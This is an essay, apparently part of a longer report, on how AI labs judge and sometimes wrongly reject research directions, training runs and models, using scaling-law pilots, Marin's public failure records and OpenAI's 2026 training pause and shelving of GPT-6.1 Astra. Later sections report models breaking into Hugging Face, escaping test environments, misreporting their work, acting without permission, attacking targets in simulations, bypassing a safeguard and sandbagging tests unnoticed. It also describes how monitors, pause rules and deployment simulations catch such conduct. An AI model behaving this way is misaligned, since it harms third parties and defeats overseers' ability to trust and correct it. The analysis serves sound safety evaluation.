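Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the fraction into the probability that the first trial looks bad. $\Delta$ is the option's true advantage, about 0.65 percentage points for extra frames. $\omega$ is the amount by which luck inflates the score of the current best, about 1 point. $\sigma$ is the noise in one comparison, 1.65 points, and $\rho$ is the chance that the loop reconsiders a rejection, 7.6%. The formula gives 54%, and 6 of 12 runs never raised the frame count. The probability would fall to 40% with four times as many validation questions, or to 29% if the loop reconsidered half of all rejections.

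Research staff may behave differently from this agent. They sometimes keep arguing for a favourite idea after a bad result, and many of the practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed expected their organisations to return to an abandoned project. But those projects may never get a second trial, and there seems to be no comparable count for people at AI labs.

Denrell and March found that organisations try more new and risky things when they remember past results less reliably. A lab that keeps a careful list of its failures without recording how weak the evidence was could therefore make its mistaken rejections last longer.

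### When dropping weak options early is right

The strongest argument against worrying about mistaken rejections is that computing power is limited. A lab that uses chips to explore uncertain options has fewer left for the ones it knows to work. Researchers often study this trade-off as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must choose which of several slot machines with unknown payouts to play. Denrell accepts that it makes little sense to keep trying an option after early trials show it to be much worse than the alternatives. A lab could be wrong about dozens of dropped methods and still have used its chips as well as anyone could. Denrell and March likewise warn that protecting against the effect means staying longer with options that really are poor.

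*Cautious Exploitation* supports much of this with a simulation in which organisations choose 100 times among 100 options, each with its own fixed chance of success. Under the best policy, an organisation always chose the option it rated highest, and after each result moved its rating of that option only a tenth of the way towards the result. It earned about 21% less than an organisation that knew the best option from the start. Adding a good deal of random exploration to the same slow learning raised the shortfall to about 44%. An organisation following the best policy tried only 7 or 8 of the 100 options, so it learned nothing about more than 90 of them.

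The simulation doesn't support giving up after one bad result, however. Organisations that let the latest result entirely replace their earlier opinion lost about 32%. The best policy did well because it kept using good options despite occasional failures. Likewise, a lab can give low priority to a method that started poorly, but it shouldn't rule the method out for good. Lin and colleagues estimate that the extra frames the agent declared "MINED OUT" still had about a 29% chance of being an improvement.

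Some protection against mistaken rejections may also be possible without extra trials. Lin and colleagues compared two versions of an improved loop, each with five trials a round in its opening stage. One version left all five to the agent, while the other reserved two for planned changes regardless of earlier results. The version with reserved trials scored 70.1% on the separate questions, compared with 67.3% for the other, though these are averages of only three runs each. The trials were also small, and a lab can't set aside two-fifths of its largest training runs in the same way.

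### When other people's results correct the error

A lab doesn't have to repeat a trial if someone else has published the result, but labs have so far published few results that would help them check a rejection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a curve showing how the pre-training error of Anthropic's models has fallen over time, after OpenAI published its own. Kaplan notes that labs rarely share such data. Both curves describe models that the companies went on to train, so they don't help a lab much in judging whether it was right to drop a method.

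Outside results help most when others tried the option without relying on the same early evidence. In the video experiments, two agents started separately and had different luck. If they had shared their results, the agent that gave up could have corrected its mistake after seeing the other succeed with more frames.

Sharing results can also preserve an error, as Denrell points out about online reviews. Customers avoid a product with poor reviews, so few people try it and leave better ones. Similarly, if one lab reports early on that a training method failed and the others avoid it as a result, a single unlucky trial can lead the whole field to reject the method. Publishing the trial's size and raw results would at least let a rival judge whether the method deserved another try.

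## Training runs and research directions that were dropped

Whether a dropped method deserves another try depends largely on how the lab tested it. Labs seldom retest a method that did badly in a pilot by chance, which is known as the hot stove effect, but pilots also mislead labs for other reasons. Labs are also running more pilots. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. AI agents now do much of the coding there, but people still decide which results to pursue and what to scale up or pause.

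### Forecasting a large run from small ones

A lab that wants to know whether a new training method will improve its next large model typically works like this:

1. It trains several small models with the method, giving each one perhaps ten times as much computing as the last.
2. It records each model's final loss, which is its error at predicting text it hasn't seen.
3. It fits a curve to those losses and extends the curve to the size of the planned run.
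4. It does the same for its current method and compares the two forecasts.
5. If the new method looks better by enough to justify the cost, the lab moves on to a larger trial. Otherwise it stops.

The usual curve is a power law:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the amount of computing, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. $A$ sets how far above $E$ a small model starts, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the loss falls toward $E$ as computing increases.

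These forecasts can be very good. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting such a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Abilities are harder to forecast than loss, and OpenAI acknowledged in the report that some remained hard to predict.

Labs also need a stopping rule for runs already under way. Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015), in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks by Extrapolation of Learning Curves*, proposed extending the curve of a run in progress and stopping the run if

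$$P(\text{final result beats the best earlier run} \mid \text{results so far}) < 0.05$$

If those probabilities are accurate, fewer than 1 in 20 of the stopped runs would have won. A lab can check this directly only by finishing some of the runs it would otherwise have stopped, which it can afford with small models but rarely with large ones.

### Why a good method can fail its pilot

The simplest reason is that learning curves can cross. Suppose a lab's current method follows $L = 2.0 + 1.0\,C^{-0.10}$ and a new one follows $L = 2.0 + 1.2\,C^{-0.13}$, with $C = 1$ for the smallest pilot. The new method starts with a higher loss but improves faster.

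| Computing (smallest pilot = 1) | Loss, current method | Loss, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pilot) | 3.000 | 3.200 |
| 10 (pilot) | 2.794 | 2.890 |
| 100 (pilot) | 2.631 | 2.659 |
| 10,000 (planned run) | 2.398 | 2.362 |

The new method does worse at all three pilot sizes, so a lab that only compared the pilots would drop it. If the lab fitted curves to the results, it would expect the new method to overtake the other at about 440 times the smallest pilot's compute and to do better in the planned run. But this forecast is sensitive to the new method's exponent. If the exponent were 0.12 instead of 0.13, the method's loss in the largest pilot would rise by only about 0.03, yet the crossing point would move to about 9,100 times the smallest pilot's compute and the two methods would finish the planned run almost level.

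*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten network designs and found that the best one changed with scale. Rankings can also change during training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares optimisers, the rules training software uses to turn a model's errors into adjustments. An optimiser that is behind partway through could finish ahead, because the software normally makes the adjustments smaller towards the end and some optimisers gain more from this than others.

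Another cause is poor tuning. Every method has settings, and a lab has usually spent years finding good ones for its current method and perhaps a week on the new one. Poor tuning of the current method can also make a new one look better than it is. Earlier papers had reported that new optimisers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* found that, when AdamW was tuned equally carefully, they were only about 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Programming errors can also make a good idea look bad in the results. OpenAI describes research as a chain of steps, from designing an improvement to building the software that tests it at scale, and a failure at any step can hold up the whole chain.

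In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Researchers had worked out most of the parts of modern neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks ran badly on ordinary processors and became practical only with graphics chips. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats with a project a year later that did the same task on two processor cores and four graphics chips. A pilot run before graphics chips were in use would have shown correctly that large neural networks were impractical, but it would have been a mistake to keep that conclusion after the hardware changed.

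Some methods outperform the alternatives only when trained on enough data. A vision transformer is an image-recognition network adapted from the design used in language models. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) found that when trained on about a million images, it did a few percentage points worse than similarly sized convolutional networks, an established design that slides small filters across a picture. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, it caught up and then overtook them. A lab that had tested only on the smaller dataset would have had a clean, repeatable result in favour of dropping the vision transformer.

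### A hundred directions, ten of them good

Even reliable pilot experiments can lead a lab to drop a fair share of good ideas. Suppose a lab considers 100 research directions, and 10 of them are good, meaning they would improve its large models enough to repay their cost. 70% of the good directions pass the pilots, as do 20% of the rest.

| | Good | Not good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the pilot | 7 | 18 | 25 |
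| Rejected | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The lab is right about 72 of its 75 rejections, or 96%, but the other three are 30% of its good directions. Staff who review the rejections will find that most were correct, so they could easily conclude that the process has no problem.

The lab would do better to pilot new directions than to retest rejected ones at random to recover the missing three. Only 4% of the rejected directions are good, so 10 random retests would find 0.4 good ones on average, even if the retests never erred. If the retests have the same 70% and 20% pass rates as the original pilots, and the errors are independent, 0.28 good directions and about 1.9 poor ones would pass on average. In 10 pilots of entirely new directions from a similar pool, 0.7 good ones would pass on average.

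Retesting is more worthwhile when the lab has a reason to choose particular pilots. Suppose the lab had noted that 15 of the 75 rejected pilots were badly tuned, and that 2 of the 3 lost directions are among those 15. Ten retests drawn from that group would include 1.3 good directions on average, and properly tuned pilots would pass about 0.9 of them, compared with 0.7 from new directions. A new kind of chip or a rival's success with something similar would also be a good reason to retest. To use any of these reasons, the lab needs to know why each pilot failed, so a list of 75 rejections marked "didn't work" isn't enough.

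The conclusion depends on the numbers, which are invented. Random retests would compare more favourably if the lab's pilots were worse or if good new ideas were getting scarce.

### Old architectures tried again

Retests of real architectures have had mixed results. Many researchers left convolutional networks too early, or at least for a weak reason. After vision transformers took over, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained convolutional networks on a Google collection of about four billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips. After further training on the standard ImageNet collection, their best network reached 90.4% accuracy, roughly what vision transformers achieved with comparable computing. Much of the transformers' apparent superiority had come from the amount of data and computing used to train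 them. Still, the convolutional networks only matched the transformers, so researchers who had switched probably lost little on this task.

There is also strong evidence for leaving most dropped ideas alone. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many published changes to the transformer, the design behind most language models, in one shared codebase. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly either minor changes or ones originally developed in that same codebase. This suggests that many of the published gains depended on details of the original software. However, the researchers mostly used the same training settings for every variant, so some changes may have failed because the settings weren't tuned for them.

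In a more recent case, language-model developers largely abandoned recurrent networks, which read text in order and carry a running memory, for transformers after 2017. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues trained an updated recurrent design at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. They found that it compared well with transformers given the same amount of computing, with a larger advantage on long texts. One of the researchers, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original version in the 1990s, so the team presumably tuned the design expertly but also had an interest in the result. Their largest model was also far smaller than leading models.

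Results from small pilot models don't always hold for larger ones. MiniMax had built an earlier model that mixed full attention, the transformer's usual way of relating each word to the others, with linear attention, which takes less computation. *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025) explains why the company went back to full attention alone. Its small mixed models had matched ordinary ones on standard tests, but larger mixed models were weaker at multi-step reasoning. In the same month, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reported in *Kimi Linear* (2025) that its own mixed model beat full attention when it trained both in the same way. The two companies used different versions of linear attention and different tests, so both may be right about their own models.

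It is hard to draw a success rate from cases like these, because publication bias probably favours retests that revive a famous old idea.

### Rejections that labs have explained

Labs sometimes explain in public why they dropped a direction, but outsiders can check some of those explanations much better than others.

Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders is among the easiest cases to check. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many features, in the hope that people can understand each one. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these features helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, a much simpler detector fitted directly to the network's activity, did better. Training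 the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave the research lower priority and said that the field had probably invested too much in it.

Others can repeat that comparison, because the team described its method and anyone can download the Gemma models it used. Repeating it isn't enough to check the wider judgement, because the team tested the tool mainly on one practical task. A tool can fail there and still be useful for, say, discovering behaviour nobody thought to look for. Google DeepMind also didn't drop this work entirely. It released a large new set of sparse autoencoders, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025.

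DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released less information. Its *DeepSeek-R1* report (January 2025), on a model that reasons at length before answering, has a short section on "unsuccessful attempts". One was to reward the model for each correct reasoning step, not only for the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or to judge automatically whether one was right, and the model learned to exploit the judge. The other was a tree search like those in game-playing programs, which try many continuations and follow the promising ones. Text allows far more continuations than chess, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough model to guide the search. The company added that its failures didn't mean the methods could never work.

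DeepSeek's account of its failed attempts was useful to rivals because it named specific obstacles. But the original report gave no scores, model sizes or settings for those attempts, so readers couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had spent a week or six months on tree search. If other labs dropped tree search because of that account, they were relying mostly on DeepSeek's reputation.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, would move from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could pay off within 18 months. The change was a judgement about priorities more than a failed experiment. A complete account had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were making progress. Outsiders may be able to judge by mid-2028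 whether the new work paid off, but they won't be able to see what the team would have discovered had it kept its older aim.

OpenAI has described a similar choice about mathematics. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company could probably make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but gives priority to automating AI research and alignment research because these seem more urgent. Pachocki also writes that from about 2017 the company increasingly built its research around a few directions that promised to keep improving with more computing. That strategy has worked well for OpenAI, but it made the company least likely to test ideas whose benefits don't depend on scale, so OpenAI can't learn from its own record how many of those ideas were good.

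### Marin's public record of failures

Marin, an open AI lab that began at Stanford University, makes far more of its dropped work public. Its researchers register experiments publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub before running them, and they publish the results whether or not the experiments work.

Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* list the conclusions, often in a single line. Adding reformatted Wikipedia pages in the last stage of training gave "No major improvement compared to control", and the researchers reached the same conclusion for scientific papers and for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A method for carrying settings over from small models to large ones was "not worth it compared to our heuristic version". A quality filter that used Stack Exchange as its example of good text seemed to give a better loss than filters based on two other sources. Somebody noted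 beside that result that this "seems like a loose end", which is a reason to retest it.

The list covers only experiments with at least one run or report, so it omits ideas that researchers rejected without either. Its one-line conclusions also don't show how strong the evidence was, although many entries link to the discussion and to charts of the runs.

One entry covers using scaling laws to predict how Marin's main models would perform. Forecasts are most useful when a lab publishes them before the run. If a run ends at a loss of 2.46 against a forecast of 2.40, the lab has a reason to reconsider its choice of method, whereas without the forecast, 2.46 might have looked like a success.

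Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model describes in unusual detail how the team mistakenly rejected QK-Norm, a step that keeps certain numbers in the network's attention calculation from growing too large. The team's recipe had trained smoothly without QK-Norm at 8 billion parameters, and a trial at 70 billion had also been stable without it. Those results, from models smaller and larger than the planned one, were better evidence than most labs have before a large run.

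The loss in the 32-billion-parameter run soon began to jump more often than it had with the smaller model. Outside advisers disagreed about whether this mattered. The team tried limiting the size of each adjustment and skipping suspicious ones, which made the jumps smaller but didn't stop them. After 80,000 steps, the run had become unmanageable.

The team then tried to rescue the run without changing the network. Rebuilding the optimiser's records from an earlier saved copy kept training steady for a few thousand steps, until the jumps returned. Switching to a newer optimiser called Muon also helped briefly before the loss began to climb. The team then added QK-Norm and resumed from the copy saved at step 80,000. The jumps disappeared, and although the loss rose at first, it recovered within about 10 billion tokens (the small pieces of text on which a model trains), a small fraction of the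 roughly 2.7 trillion the run had already used.

Marin discovered this mistake because the option it had chosen failed visibly. If the model without QK-Norm had ended up only 2% worse, probably nobody would have suspected the earlier decision. The failure still doesn't prove that QK-Norm was necessary. The Marin team pointed out that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, so better settings might have been enough.

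The team may have been wrong to reject Muon. They tried it to rescue a run that was already in trouble and, to save time, kept a schedule designed for the old optimiser. According to the retrospective, Muon probably needs more time for proper tuning in this setting. With these details, anyone who returns to the question can see that the trial was weak evidence against Muon, which they couldn't have learned from a note that it had failed.

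Marin also rejected a finished version of the model. Under one standard question format, this version scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The team found that the training data included some of the test's questions in a different format, which seems to have lowered the model's score on the standard one. It also found that its method of shuffling the data had been poor. It went back to the copy saved at 160,000 steps and repeated the last stage with cleaner mathematical data, a better shuffle and, later, some extra programming text. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, and the average over 19 tests from 63.0 to 65.2.

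The team trained both versions to the end, so it could compare them directly, which labs can rarely do with a rejected run. The discarded stage used about 1.1 trillion tokens, roughly a seventh of all the tokens the project processed, excluding short diagnostic runs. But the team changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

Marin's experience shows that a lab can keep detailed public records of failed runs while it is still training the model. Marin had free computing from Google and no product to protect, and it was inviting outside help. A commercial lab competing for customers would have more reasons to keep such records private, and might not publish them.

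### Predicting results without running the experiment

If a lab could predict experiments' results well enough, it could spend less on choosing which ones to retest. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can make such predictions. They took pairs of research ideas, such as two methods for getting round a chatbot's safeguards, from conference papers that reported the results. A model then had to predict which idea in each pair would score higher on a set of benchmarks. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and the test pairs were all published after the underlying model's training data ended.

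One system combined a specially trained version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a program that searched for relevant papers. It picked the better idea in 77% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On a set of language-processing ideas, it scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for a group of 25 human experts. Models without the special training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. Those models date from 2025, and current ones may well be better at this.

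The experts were choosing between plausible ideas, since both ideas in each pair had been good enough to appear in a paper. They might do much better at spotting hopeless ones. But ideas that narrowly fail a pilot also tend to be plausible, and for these the result suggests that a researcher's instinct is a weak reason for leaving them dropped.

The system was less accurate on unpublished ideas, scoring 63.6%. That figure is probably the better guide for a lab's own rejected directions, and ranking them with that accuracy would help only modestly in the 100-direction example. Suppose the system ranked a good rejected direction above a poor one 63.6% of the time, and its scores for the two groups followed normal curves of equal width. The 10 highest-ranked of the 75 rejected directions would then include about 0.8 good ones, twice as many as a random 10. After a pilot that passes 70% of good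 directions, the lab would keep about 0.55. That is still less than the 0.7 expected from 10 new directions, and the lab could use the same system to pick better new ones.

The system learned from published comparisons, but most ideas that fail in a pilot are never published. A model trained this way may be worst at judging the kinds of ideas that labs usually drop. Lab records of failed pilots could help, if the labs also noted how weak each trial was.

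### The run that OpenAI put on hold

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run over safety doubts. The company's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Separately, preliminary evidence suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's rapid research progress added to the urgency. The company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), it had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

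While the large run was on hold, OpenAI carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing OpenAI used for reinforcement-learning experiments with Astra-class models went to runs that tested safety and security improvements.

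Predicting a large model's behaviour from smaller runs resembles forecasting its loss from them, but the evidence is weaker. A lab can measure loss precisely at every size and fit a curve to it. Misbehaviour may be rare, and a more capable model may find ways to misbehave that a smaller one couldn't, so a large run might produce misbehaviour even if the small runs didn't. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. The smaller runs are probably better evidence about the safeguards. If a model can't escape a sealed test environment, or monitoring software catches it trying, OpenAI has learned something about safeguards it will use again in the large run, though a stronger model would still test them harder.

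OpenAI also introduced a stopping rule for training and tests in which models use tools. Automated monitors look for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If the staff can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the rule for weak learning curves, which lets a run continue unless the evidence against it is strong. Pausing by default seems sensible here, because a lab can usually resume a paused run from a saved copy but can't undo a break-in. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it watches.

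The delay left few chips idle. On 7 August, OpenAI began to require more secure research environments for Astra. In the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in that work and that the total fell by about 2%. Staff accounts are consistent with researchers having moved their work to other models, though OpenAI doesn't claim to have proved this.

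OpenAI's decision to hold back the large run is hard to judge afterwards because the chips were used for other work, and the run has to be compared with whatever replaced it. The hold may have set OpenAI back less than it seems if the replacement work produced a better training method, and it may have reduced risk less than it seems if that work produced dangerous abilities in other models. The company's figures cover how much computing moved, but not what the work achieved.

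Outsiders also had to take the reason for the pause largely on trust. The Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) quoted online commenters who wondered whether other labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that were going badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a case from a real safety pause. OpenAI showed no particular sign of doing this, since it published its reasons and accepted delays. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the pause would affect later releases, though the company still expected to launch a new model soon. But a loss curve, a forecast made before the pause or the results of the smaller runs would have been better evidence than the announcement alone.

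In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It wants these documents eventually to become full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use, though it accepts that AI models are harder to analyse with the same rigour. Such a document would record the lab's reasoning at the time of the decision, but a lab that writes one only when it wants to continue would leave no comparable record of the runs it abandons.

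The current status of the largest run is unclear. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The article, a Reuters report, doesn't say whether this included the run held back in August.

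## Models that were trained but not released

A lab can still test a finished model that it has shelved, but it can't see how the public would have used it.

### What a non-release leaves open

People tend to ask whether a withheld model would have caused harm. The more useful question is how much more harm there would have been with the model than there was without it:

$$\text{harm avoided} = H_{\text{release}} - H_{\text{no release}}$$

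Suppose a withheld AI agent would have taken 100 seriously unauthorised actions in its first month. If the people who would have used it stay with an older model that takes 70, withholding the agent prevents 30 such actions rather than 100. If they switch to a rival's model that takes 120, withholding the agent leads to 20 more than releasing it would have, even though the lab's own products look safer.

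An unreleased model can also cause harm while the lab uses it internally. An internal-only OpenAI model was the main driver of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the company's later training pause as a response to an unreleased model escaping its test environment.

The benefit forgone is likewise only the difference between the withheld model and the best alternative available to users. Withholding a model also forgoes what the lab and others would have learned from public use, such as faults that appear only when millions of people try things no tester thought of. Those lessons have some value even if the release goes badly, though the lab may recover many of them when it releases its next model. A decision to withhold can therefore be right about harm and still give up substantial benefits and lessons.

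### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026. It would have followed GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the new model. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

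Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users, and didn't always tell them truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

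NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent model is more likely to finish a hard job, but also more likely to work around a missing permission. Some of the benefit that users missed out on may therefore have come from the same behaviour that made the model risky.

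*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer and would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's base model to build later versions of GPT-6. Jackson expected some people to call the decision to scrap the model a publicity stunt. That seems unlikely, because the announcement came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, some users said they would switch to Anthropic, and investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Even if the decision was sincere, it could still have been a mistake.

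The public accounts of the decision name the two faults but give no test scores, error rates or pass marks, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a system card (the safety report that normally accompanies a release) for this model. The missing results matter because OpenAI compared the model with an unusually well-behaved predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol in one large simulation. If Sol got 100 flags and GPT-6 Astra got 50, a GPT-6.1 Astra that got 75 would be much worse than its predecessor but still better than Sol, which OpenAI had been selling. Outsiders can't tell whether the shelved model fell between the two or was worse than both.

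Some coverage made the faults sound worse than Jain did. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, wrote that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Zeff wrote that the model was not always honest with users about its actions, which could be as ordinary as claiming to have run a check it had skipped.

It is also unclear what training produced GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 August, a month before it shelved the model, OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement-learning run that it had held back over the summer. The run was meant for future versions of Astra, but this version may not have come from it.

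### Why GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't settle the question

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced it.

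Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra now causes no serious trouble. Perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra was dangerous and OpenAI fixed the problem, or perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra would have been fine as well. Say an observer thinks these equally likely, and expects a smooth GPT-6.2 release with 90% probability in the first case and 95% in the second. After a smooth release, the probability that the shelved model was dangerous becomes

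$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.49$$

It has fallen by about one percentage point. On these numbers, the observer would learn more from a bad release, which is twice as likely in the first case, but there would still be a one-in-three chance that GPT-6.1 Astra had been harmless. The new model's faults could also come from whatever OpenAI changed.

OpenAI was willing to release GPT-6.2 Astra with a partial remedy even though the model had become worse in one aspect of honesty. The company therefore didn't shelve GPT-6.1 Astra under a rule that no measure may get worse. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were presumably larger or harder to fix, but without the scores this is a guess.

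Because an improved model came out in November, users waited only 17 to 47 days longer than planned, assuming GPT-6.1 Astra would have been released in October. That is a small loss for most people, although OpenAI's competitors had those weeks to win customers.

### Pre-release tests and internal use

Since the successor is so little help, anyone judging the decision needs proxy evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra itself, most obviously from pre-release tests. These show what a model does in situations that testers thought to set up, and different testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Yet on the day that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.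 As Jackson recounts, it created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. The two findings may both be correct, because the tasks were different, but a lab that had run only one set of tests would have formed a very different view of the model depending on which set it ran.

Another difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra frequently seemed aware that the institute's attacks took place in a simulation. It also attacked targets it had described as real, so this awareness doesn't necessarily make the results less worrying. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing, at least when testers told it to. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported more signs that the model recognised tests. A good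 result from such a model is weaker evidence than it looks, and a bad result is harder to dismiss, so GPT-6.1 Astra's failures are probably stronger evidence than passes on the same tests would have been.

Internal use is closer to ordinary use than testing is. Staff bring real work, return to the same task for days and notice things that a test designer didn't anticipate. But most are technically skilled and know the model's weaknesses, and hardly any will try to use it for fraud. OpenAI now also requires models like Astra to pass alignment tests before staff can use them. The requirement is sensible, given what unreleased models have done, but the company then gets no evidence from staff use about the models that do worst, so its feedback is one-sided even before release.

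A lab can make better use of internal evidence by checking how well it predicted the public behaviour of earlier models. OpenAI monitors every use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, both inside and outside the company, and says the two monitoring systems are similar. Suppose the monitors flag 10 in every 10,000 internal tasks and 15 in every 10,000 public ones. If a later model got 20 flags per 10,000 internal tasks before the company shelved it, a first estimate for public use would be 30 per 10,000. This assumes the ratio of public to internal flags stays the same from one model to the next, which a lab could check once it has a few released models to compare.

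### Replaying real tasks in a simulation

Deployment simulation tries to get some of the realism of use without the release. In outline, it works like this:

1. The lab collects tasks that people gave an earlier model, with the files and instructions that went with them.
2. It gives the new model the same starting point and lets it work, using copies or imitations of the real tools so that mistakes do no damage.
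3. An automated monitor reads each attempt and flags misbehaviour by severity.
4. The lab compares the flags with those for the earlier model.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex. The halving of serious flags comes from this simulation. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model never tried to bypass Auto-Review, a Codex safeguard, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so at a rate of 5%. GPT-6 Astra was also much less likely to claim it had completed work it hadn't done.

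The simulation is probably the best available evidence about a model that is never released. If OpenAI ran it on GPT-6.1 Astra, publishing the flag rate would be more informative than any of the company's statements so far, because readers could compare the shelved model directly with two released ones. However, the method has several weaknesses.

Staff and the public use models for different tasks. The invented figures below show flags per 1,000 tasks for two models. In this example, staff tasks are 90% coding and 10% office work, while public tasks are 40% coding and 60% office work.

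| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Office tasks | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Average over staff tasks | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Average over public tasks | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The new model gets 36% fewer flags in the simulation, but it would get slightly more with the public. A lab can correct for this by weighting each type of task by how common it is in public use, as long as the simulation includes every type. Staff don't ask Codex to help them steal from strangers, so weighting can't show how a model responds to people who do.

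Rare failures are another problem. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has about a 58% chance of never appearing in 54,000. If the public gave the released model 10 million tasks a day, the fault would occur about 100 times daily.

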